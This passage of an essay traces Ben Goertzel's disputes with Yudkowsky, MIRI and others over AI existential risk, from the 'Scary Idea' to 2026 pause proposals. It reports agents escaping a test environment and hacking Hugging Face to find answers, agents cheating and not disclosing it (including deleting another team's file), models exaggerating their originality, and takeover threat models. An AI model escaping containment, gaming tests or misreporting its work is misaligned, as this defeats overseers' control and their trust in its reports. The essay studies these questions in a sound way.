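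Goertzel proposed building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video-game characters, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. Researchers would develop a theory from the results, and humanity would then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an AI guardian. A believer in the Scary Idea would answer that one of the toddlers might rapidly become superintelligent before then. If Goertzel was right that nobody can prove an AGI safe, that reassures only people who think an unproven one will probably be safe, and gives everyone else a reason never to build AGI.

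### Replies to the post

Yudkowsky does not appear to have published a reply, but Robin Hanson did, in *Goertzel on Friendly AI* (2010). Hanson was sceptical that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. He also doubted that, if it could, its creators could constrain it with a provably friendly design, especially if they were a small and secretive team.

Hanson nevertheless thought a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI was likely in another sense. He expected machine intelligence to help the world economy grow suddenly and enormously faster, and competition to produce creatures whose values differed from ours. Like Goertzel, he could accept this, because our own values differ from our ancestors'. He thought trying to prevent it through a world government would be riskier. Hanson agreed with Goertzel about what to do but was much less hopeful that human values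 would last.

Some LessWrong readers objected that the Scary Idea could backfire. Cautious builders work more slowly, so frightening the responsible ones might let someone who did not care about the risks build AGI first. Legg had made the same point earlier, and it suggests that persuading individual researchers would never have been enough.

Goertzel had also cited other futurists who did not accept the Scary Idea, including Hanson, Ray Kurzweil and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Four years later Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to make the idea respectable.

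### Random minds and likely minds

The Singularity Institute answered Goertzel at length in 2012, when its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, debated him in writing. The first half, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), discusses whether anyone had ever made a proper case for the Scary Idea.

In 2010, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute gave a guest lecture to a class Goertzel was teaching with his father. As Goertzel remembered the exchange, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random had effectively no chance of being friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, raise it in a caring way and make it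 part of society. She then argued that the risk was at least not zero, and that with so much at stake it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel said he had had much the same argument with Yudkowsky years before.

Goertzel was right that even if most possible minds are unfriendly, the ones people build need not be. Most ways of arranging steel would not make a bridge, yet bridges don't usually fall down. But engineers can build good bridges only because they can predict what steel will do. Yudkowsky had put the argument better in 2008, when he wrote about "the smallness of the target in the search space". If few possible minds are friendly, builders have to aim accurately, and good intentions will not help them much unless they can control what the AI comes to want.

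A LessWrong reader wrote a version of the argument that does not rely on random minds. In this version, a hard takeoff makes the AI immensely powerful, and its goals become fixed along the way. Unless those goals include everything that matters to people, the result will be horrible. The AI is very unlikely to arrive at human values by itself, because they are not a natural category. This version depends heavily on a hard takeoff and on the claim that leaving out even one value would be disastrous, but Goertzel's reply to Salamon does not address it.

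In the dialogue, Goertzel asked the Singularity Institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the idea was common there and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to work through the arguments and then write them up for whatever he still believed. Goertzel said he would give up his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

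### Stupid goals

Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about whether a very intelligent machine could have a very stupid goal. Goertzel's example was an AI that wants to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. His own definition of intelligence allowed for such a machine, but he felt that its goal was out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser asked by what standard the goal was stupid. The machine would keep its goal because it would produce fewer Mickey Mouses if it stopped wanting them, as in Yudkowsky's argument about Friendliness.

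Goertzel answered that real minds probably cannot run on explicit goals alone, because working everything out from goals takes too much computation. Other processes must also guide the mind, and they might gradually shift it from some goals to others. This is a reasonable account of how a goal might change, and it resembles the goal drift he had worried about in 2002. But it doesn't explain why drift should lead an AI away from stupid goals, when it could just as well lead it away from kindness. Goertzel said he had a strong intuition about this but no rigorous argument.

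*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) discusses two claims by Bostrom. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel wrote, "It may be true, but who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" instead, which says that in the actual world different levels of intelligence will tend to come with different goals. Bostrom had said it would be no harder, and probably easier, to build a superintelligence that cared only about calculating the decimals of pi than one that cared about human welfare. Goertzel thought such a simple goal was unlikely to last in a superintelligence. A LessWrong reader pointed out that many clever people have happily spent their lives on pi.

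The orthogonality thesis does not establish which goals an AI is likely to have, so Goertzel could reasonably ask for further argument. Its main use is to counter the belief that any sufficiently intelligent AI will be good. People who reject that belief still need to show that the AIs we actually build will have bad goals.

Bostrom's second claim is about convergent instrumental goals, which are subgoals, such as acquiring resources and staying in existence, that help with almost any aim. Goertzel agreed that these subgoals would make many goals easier to achieve, but he did not accept that many AIs would therefore pursue them. He thought this step assumed that AIs would arise through something like natural selection. He had made the same complaint about an earlier paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

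Muehlhauser replied that planning was enough, because an intelligent system looking for ways to achieve its goals will tend to find the ones that work for nearly every goal. This is convincing as far as it goes, since someone who plans to cross a desert wants water whether or not they have any rivals. Goertzel's more basic objection was that it might not be useful to describe a superhuman mind as pursuing goals at all. He thought calling it an optimiser was like a dog calling a human an "eating and mating power".

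Muehlhauser's own example was a machine whose final goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He wrote that the machine would be very good at solving it "by whatever means necessary", regardless of what humans wanted. This is a fair warning about a machine with vastly superhuman powers and no other final goal, but it doesn't address whether anyone is likely to build one, which is what Goertzel wanted to ask.

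Near the end, Goertzel observed that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but stopping someone else's project takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. That is true of most projects, and it explains why he expected the Singularity Institute to prove its case. The rule is less fair for a technology whose failure could kill people who never agreed to the attempt.

### Open-ended intelligence

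Goertzel (2015) reviewed Bostrom's book together with a large collection of Yudkowsky's essays in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*. He found nearly all of Bostrom's main ideas in Yudkowsky's earlier work. He called the book a more rigorous and sober version of the Scary Idea but said it was no better supported. According to Goertzel, Bostrom showed that terrible outcomes were possible and then wrote as though they were likely.

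The review is useful because it shows how much he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Goertzel listed six beliefs that he attributed to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. He tended to accept the first four:

1. Superintelligence is very likely possible.
2. Machines that improve themselves are a likely way to reach it.
3. People will find it very hard to predict what such a machine does.
4. A human-level AGI that starts with human-friendly goals and modifies itself freely will probably end up with different ones.

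Goertzel partly accepted the fifth claim, that the AI's later goals will probably have little to do with human values, but he mostly rejected the sixth, that this would quite likely end the human race.

The fourth belief weakens his answer to Salamon. He had told her that he would build a mind with friendly goals, and he now agreed that the mind would probably abandon them. He still denied that its later goals would be random, because he expected its experiences with people and the physical world to shape them. But people could influence those goals without controlling them. Parents influence their children a great deal and are often surprised by the result, and an AGI that kept rewriting itself might change far more than a child does.

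In a separate reply to the sixth belief, he said that very advanced AIs might go somewhere humans could not detect and leave us alone. He said we could know no more about this than ants can know about people who settle a new continent. That is a good reason not to claim certainty, but the analogy also suggests a danger to humans, because settlers destroy many ant colonies when they build.

In place of the orthogonality thesis, Goertzel offered "open-ended intelligence", an idea he took from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas. They describe intelligence as a process in which many interacting parts gradually organise themselves into larger wholes, with no goal fixed in advance. On this view, goals and abilities develop together. A growing mind keeps revising its goals and may suddenly drop a long-held one, much as a child takes up new interests. Goertzel therefore thought it was a mistake to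 look for an AGI that would keep its first goals forever. He wanted to ask how people could take part in the growth of the next kinds of intelligence.

If Goertzel is right, there is little reason to worry about an AI that relentlessly makes paperclips, the standard example of a stupid goal. Many of Bostrom's other examples are also less convincing. In one, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Goertzel saw this as a problem for AIs that maximise an explicit formula, and hoped that other AIs would absorb human values by living among people. He admitted that they could still learn the wrong lessons.

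But open-ended intelligence gives people no particular protection, because a mind that can drop any goal can drop its concern for us. Goertzel argued that superintelligences that did not insist on preserving their goals or identities would probably win a struggle against those that did, because they could design more powerful successors. This is a fair objection to Bostrom, who expected AIs to guard their goals, but if Goertzel is right, friendly goals are also less likely to survive. Goertzel hoped that AIs built to be cooperative would stay open to feedback. He acknowledged that his belief that AGI would do more good than harm was an intuition.

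### The AI Nanny

Goertzel was optimistic, but he also had a plan for delay. In his 2004 essay on the future of mind, he contrasted an "AI Buddha", which would improve itself without limit, with an "AI Big Brother", which would keep things stable. The AI Big Brother would be only somewhat smarter than people, and its job would be to stop anyone from developing dangerous technology. It might scan human brains around the world and, in extreme cases, alter those of rebellious AGI researchers. Goertzel disliked the idea, but he was prepared to choose it if experiments showed that self-modifying AGI was too dangerous. People could then approach the great transition very slowly, and only with the agreement of the AI and the vast majority of humans.

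By 2011 Goertzel had become more favourable to the idea and given it a kinder name. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) described an AGI with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would help to abolish disease and scarcity and prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its work. Its programming would strongly discourage it from changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and it would have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel thought people might be able to build it in a couple of decades if they really tried. In an academic paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also considered a nanny that would hold off the Singularity forever.

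According to the LessWrong wiki entry *nanny ai*, Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel disagreed, because his nanny would not have to keep the same goals while radically changing itself. That removes one hard problem, but the nanny was also supposed to avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would therefore have to work out what people would think if they knew more, which is a large part of what Yudkowsky had wanted from CEV, a proposal Goertzel considered wildly impractical.

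Goertzel also had to explain why the nanny would not change its goals and become a dictator. "But why would it change its goals?" he asked, and warned his critics not to treat it as human. A few months later, Muehlhauser made almost the same argument about the Mickey Mouse machine, and Goertzel did not accept it. He could point out that the nanny was less intelligent and that its programming held it back from redesigning itself. Even so, his plan for delay needed an AI to keep its goals for up to two centuries, while his case against the Scary Idea assumed that a more intelligent AI would abandon bad ones.

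The nanny proposal shows that Goertzel took the dangers seriously enough to consider holding back superintelligence for generations. But he never expected governments to manage this by themselves. He wrote in 2011 that if the United States stopped work on AI, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than follow its example. He wanted a machine to enforce the delay, so people would first have to build an AGI more intelligent than themselves.

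## Goertzel's replies to the calls to halt AI, 2023 to 2026

Goertzel had imagined a machine that would hold back dangerous technology for generations. In March 2023 Yudkowsky asked governments to hold it back themselves, immediately. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with technological risk, had just published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) explained that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little.

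### What Yudkowsky asked for

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big computer clusters that train AI, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs.

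AI had taken more than 60 years to go from a proposal to GPT-4, and Yudkowsky thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. AI was growing more capable much faster than anyone was learning to control it or understand what went on inside it. In most fields, people can tolerate such a gap because they learn from their failures. He argued that nobody would survive a failure with superhuman AI, so researchers would have to get it right on the first real attempt.

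Goertzel replied the following month in *Don't Shut Down AI Development* (2023). He said Yudkowsky wanted governments to "violently suppress" almost all advanced AI research, and even to bomb the server farms of rogue governments that broke an international agreement. Yudkowsky did mention airstrikes, but to enforce limits on chips and computing power, and small projects below those limits could have continued. Goertzel also made the proposal sound milder than it was in some ways. Yudkowsky would have bombed even countries that had not signed the agreement, and Goertzel did not mention the nuclear risk.

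Most of Goertzel's essay was about the letter calling for a six-month pause. He wrote that a pause of that length would make no real difference. Yudkowsky would mostly have agreed, since he thought such a pause only slightly better than nothing.

### The case against a pause

Goertzel mainly argued that LLMs cannot become AGI. He described an LLM as a program that finds requests like the user's in its memory of the web and blends the results. The web's enormous size makes it broad, but he thought it could not get far beyond what people had already written. He saw strong limits on its inventiveness, its handling of very unfamiliar situations, and its ability to sustain a long chain of careful, original reasoning. He wrote that one might argue an AI would need all of these abilities, and some sort of agency, before it could threaten anyone by itself. On this argument, a pause would stop a useful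 commercial tool without addressing the real danger.

He also appealed to the "proactionary principle" of the philosopher Max More, which puts a high value on the freedom to innovate. Goertzel took it to mean that governments should restrict a technology only when the danger is clear. In his view, they could ban an LLM that demonstrably turned its users into murderous psychopaths, but they should not ban 3D printers just because some can print guns. His test sets a higher bar for restrictions than the passage he quotes from More, which recommends measures "proportionate to the probability and magnitude of impacts". By More's standard, a moderate chance of human extinction would justify substantial restrictions even if nobody could demonstrate the danger first. And if Yudkowsky is right that humanity would not survive the first serious failure, a demonstration would come too late.

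Goertzel also argued that people would die during a delay. He put deaths from diseases of ageing at about 130,000 a day, and he quoted the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who had said there might be a 10% chance that people will die if we build AGI but a 100% chance that they will die if we don't. But a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, or about 17 years of deaths from ageing. So even someone who cared only about people alive today, and believed that AGI would cure ageing immediately, should accept a delay of up to 17 years if it removed the risk.

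Goertzel doubted that a pause would remove it. He warned, as he had in 2011, that China could take the lead if Americans slowed down. The programmer Eric S. Raymond, whom he quoted with approval, thought a moratorium would leave the most powerful AIs with the most secretive people. This is a serious objection to a voluntary pause in one country. Yudkowsky had designed his worldwide ban to avoid that problem, so an objection to his ban has to be that governments would never agree to it or could not enforce it. In 2025 Goertzel called a halt "next to impossible by this point".

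### Open development

Goertzel wanted to beat the big companies to AGI with an open system that nobody owned. He had founded SingularityNET in 2017 to run AI across a network of computers with no central controller. His AGI design, Hyperon, is recognisably a descendant of Webmind. It runs neural networks, logical inference and simulated evolution on one large shared graph of knowledge, which the system rewrites as it learns. LLMs can serve as one "lobe" of such a mind.

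By 2025 Goertzel was arguing that open development was safer as well as fairer. He said that if thousands or millions of people had a say in how an AGI developed, it would be less likely to end up with one group's narrow goals. He compared it to open-source software, which is often safer than closed software. But that is largely because outsiders can read and repair the code, and nobody can yet read a neural network that way. And no one can recall a dangerous model once people around the world have copies.

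The podcaster Liron Shapira, whose view is much closer to Yudkowsky's, pressed Goertzel on how superintelligences on an open network would behave in a May 2026 debate, published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Goertzel expected them to merge into a "mindplex", something between a mind and a society, and credited Yudkowsky with inventing the word for him years before. He thought they would cooperate because cooperation solves more problems than conflict does. Shapira suggested that joining selfish AIs together might not help much, and that Goertzel was really counting on each AI to care about sentient life. Goertzel agreed, which implies that an open network would need AIs that already had good values.

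Goertzel had a better argument about the period before superintelligence, when people would still be fighting over who controlled AGI. He didn't expect a wise world government to appear in time, so he saw a choice between AGI controlled by many groups and AGI controlled by a few men such as Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Someone who finds both options frightening has a reason to want neither, as Yudkowsky does.

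Goertzel also has a financial stake in whether AI development is halted. SingularityNET helps fund its developers with a cryptocurrency token, ASI, whose total value Shapira put at $541 million. When Shapira asked whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could, Goertzel said he would, since he expected to reach AGI before the big companies anyway.

### How long people would have

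In his essay opposing a pause, Goertzel also predicted that once AGI could do computer science, mathematics and engineering as well as a smart human, it would take "at most a few years" to redesign its code and hardware and greatly increase its intelligence. By May 2026 he expected human-level AGI in about 2029 and significantly superhuman AGI 6 to 12 months later, possibly sooner. This was somewhat closer to Yudkowsky's view than Goertzel's early position on the SL4 mailing list, where he had said to expect years rather than minutes.

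Goertzel's forecast of how quickly AGI could advance weakens his case against caution. He wanted to wait for clear evidence of danger before restricting anything, and he wanted people to teach AGI good values by working alongside it. Both take time, and by his estimate there might be less than a year between the first human-level AGI and one that people could no longer correct. He did say that a well-designed AGI would be careful about altering its own mind, as a person would be about altering their own brain with a soldering iron. But he also feared that rival governments would force their AGIs to hurry.

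In 2025 Goertzel tried to work out mathematically when an AI's goals would survive self-modification. He told Shapira he had convinced himself that a superintelligence with the right design and compassionate goals would probably keep those goals, partly because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He could not prove the same for an AGI only about as intelligent as a person. His argument therefore gives the least assurance at the stage when he expects an AGI to start rewriting itself.

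Goertzel has begun the experiments he had been recommending since 2002. His team's OmegaCLAW combines an LLM with a symbolic memory and can rewrite its own program while someone is talking to it. It sometimes misunderstood what its user wanted, and occasionally disabled itself by changing its code. The team now has it test each change on a copy first. This is a sensible precaution against breakdowns, which are easy to notice, but it could miss a slight change in the system's goals, because the copy might still work perfectly well.

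### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their central argument is based on how modern AI is trained, not on random minds. Instead of writing an AI's goals, engineers adjust billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, and many different sets of goals could produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. People ended up with a liking for sweetness, and once they were clever enough they invented calorie-free sweeteners. An AI might likewise pick up goals that happen to match its makers' wishes during training, then pursue them in very different ways once it had the power to.

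In his reply, Goertzel again dismissed the random-mind argument. He thought Yudkowsky's basic error was to treat intelligence as pure optimisation, when real minds grow through having bodies, experiences and relationships. He thought an AGI's development would depend on its design, its owners and its early work, so one that had helped teachers and doctors would turn out differently from one that had served an army.

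Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that upbringing matters, but they argue that nobody knows which upbringing produces which goals. Goertzel told Shapira that raising a kind child is "not that hard" and that three of his own had turned out well. But he conceded that children are born with a capacity for compassion and that designers would have to build that capacity into an AGI, which Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can do yet.

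Goertzel also argued that intelligence and values go together in practice, even if the orthogonality thesis is true in theory. Mammals are generally more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and humans feel compassion for a wider range of creatures than other mammals do. The argument has some merit, because it takes intelligence to understand another creature's suffering. But mammals also raise helpless young, which may explain their compassion better, and humans kill tens of billions of farm animals every year. Goertzel told Shapira that he had tried to convince himself of a stronger claim, that even a nasty superintelligence would become kind, but had not managed to.

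Goertzel accused the book of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader of his essay pointed out that the book's warning covers superintelligence built with anything like current technology. Goertzel distrusts that technology too, and considers LLMs a poor basis for moral agency. He told Shapira that an AGI needs motives at its core rather than "a shallow agentic wrapper around a next token predictor". He worries less than Yudkowsky mainly because he doesn't think LLMs will reach AGI. If they do, his view that they are a poor basis for moral agency would be a reason for alarm.

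### Can LLMs invent?

In 2023 Goertzel said that an LLM trained only on music written before 1900 would never invent jazz. He also endorsed a challenge from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to train an LLM only on text from before a certain year and see whether it could discover a scientific principle that people found later. He thought it "almost certain" that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would still be unable to make large creative leaps.

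He was wrong about mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are too hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper horribly written, but said that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code". Another result speeds up matrix multiplication with an entirely different method from earlier ones. A third answers a question that Aaronson had helped to pose in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most experts expected. These results were new, so no program could have looked them up.

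AI can now also carry out long chains of reasoning. Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and that the version for computer checking runs to 17.4 million lines. Muehlhauser's imaginary machine of 2012 would have solved this problem by any means necessary, whereas the real models worked on it because a person had asked them to.

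Mathematicians had already posed most of these problems, however, and nobody had asked the AI to invent anything as new as jazz. A test closer to Marcus's challenge gave a much poorer result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave each of two models 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and asked them to invent a new way of training AI. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how slowly its method ran, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced better scores, and both exaggerated how original their work was.

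Owen and Bye add that models are improving exceptionally fast, so the result may not hold for long. For now, AI seems much more inventive when it can check its answers exactly than when it has to judge noisy experiments. Goertzel had also put a time limit on his own claim. He told people in February 2026 to enjoy their advantage in imaginative leaps "for a couple more years", according to CoinDesk's *AI could outhink us in 2 years, Ben Goertzel says* (2026).

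He could also say that these systems are no longer LLMs in the sense he meant. He told Shapira that LLMs succeed at mathematics and programming because engineers connect them to programs that check proofs or run code, and those programs supply the contact with reality that LLMs lack. Developers have also trained them extensively by trial and error, which is quite different from imitating the web. So his claim about LLMs that only predict text may still be true, but it no longer supports his argument against the pause. The open letter covered any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, and companies made today's agents by training larger LLMs and building on them, without needing anything like Hyperon.

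These agents also have some of the agency that Goertzel found missing in 2023. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The hack was well short of a threat to humanity, but Reddit and TikTok, whose risks Goertzel had compared with those of LLMs, have never done anything like it.

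Goertzel ended his 2023 essay by quoting Aaronson, who had declined to sign the letter because the story leading from a GPT-5 training run to everyone's death had too many gaps. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson wrote that sceptics used to say they would panic once AI agents escaped containment and solved great mathematical problems. Both had now happened, and he wrote that "the wild prophecies have come true". He was talking about the warning signs, which do not fill every gap in the story but are the kind of evidence Goertzel had asked for before he would consider restrictions.

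### Do more capable models behave better?

If intelligence and good values tend to go together, more capable models should cheat less. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

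OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Astra and Fable are among the most capable models, so their low rates seem at first to support Goertzel.

But the companies also train their models differently, and some probably work much harder than others to prevent cheating, so a low rate could come from that work rather than from intelligence. To separate the two, researchers would have to give models of different ability the same training. The figures support Goertzel's more modest claim that developers can influence how an AI behaves. They are weak evidence of what it wants, because an agent can follow the rules of a task without caring about anyone, and a capable one may realise that it is taking a test. They don't support open development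 either, since several open models were among the worst, although the companies behind them may have spent less on the problem.

Other evidence from 2026 fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view better. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Nobody had meant to teach them this, and the book warns about such unintended results. But the finding also fits Goertzel's view that an AI's early experience shapes its character.

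### Slowing down without stopping

By 2026 some of the people building the most powerful models wanted to slow down too. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on pacing automated AI research. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

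This is far less than Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, wants. Its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers several possible futures, including one with light regulation like today's and one in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except the one in which countries build an "off switch" for AI development and then halt it. A 90-day wait makes sense if evaluators know what to look for and can find it in that time, but Yudkowsky estimated that solving the safety problem would take 30 years.

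Amodei's proposal is harder for Goertzel to dismiss than the 2023 letter was, because it applies to AI that helps to build AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. If so, LLMs can bring AGI closer even if they never become AGI, and slowing their development would delay AGI.

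Goertzel's worry about who would end up in control applies more strongly to Amodei's plan than to Yudkowsky's. He wrote in 2025 that fear of AI could lead to "regulatory capture", with rules that leave AGI in the hands of a small elite. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the same phrase about Amodei's plan. Large companies can afford evaluators and risk assessments much more easily than a volunteer project. An AGI running on thousands of privately owned computers would also have no head office to inspect and no single owner whom a government could order to stop. Goertzel designed his network that way to keep AGI out of the hands of presidents and corporations, but the design would also make the AGI very difficult to switch off.
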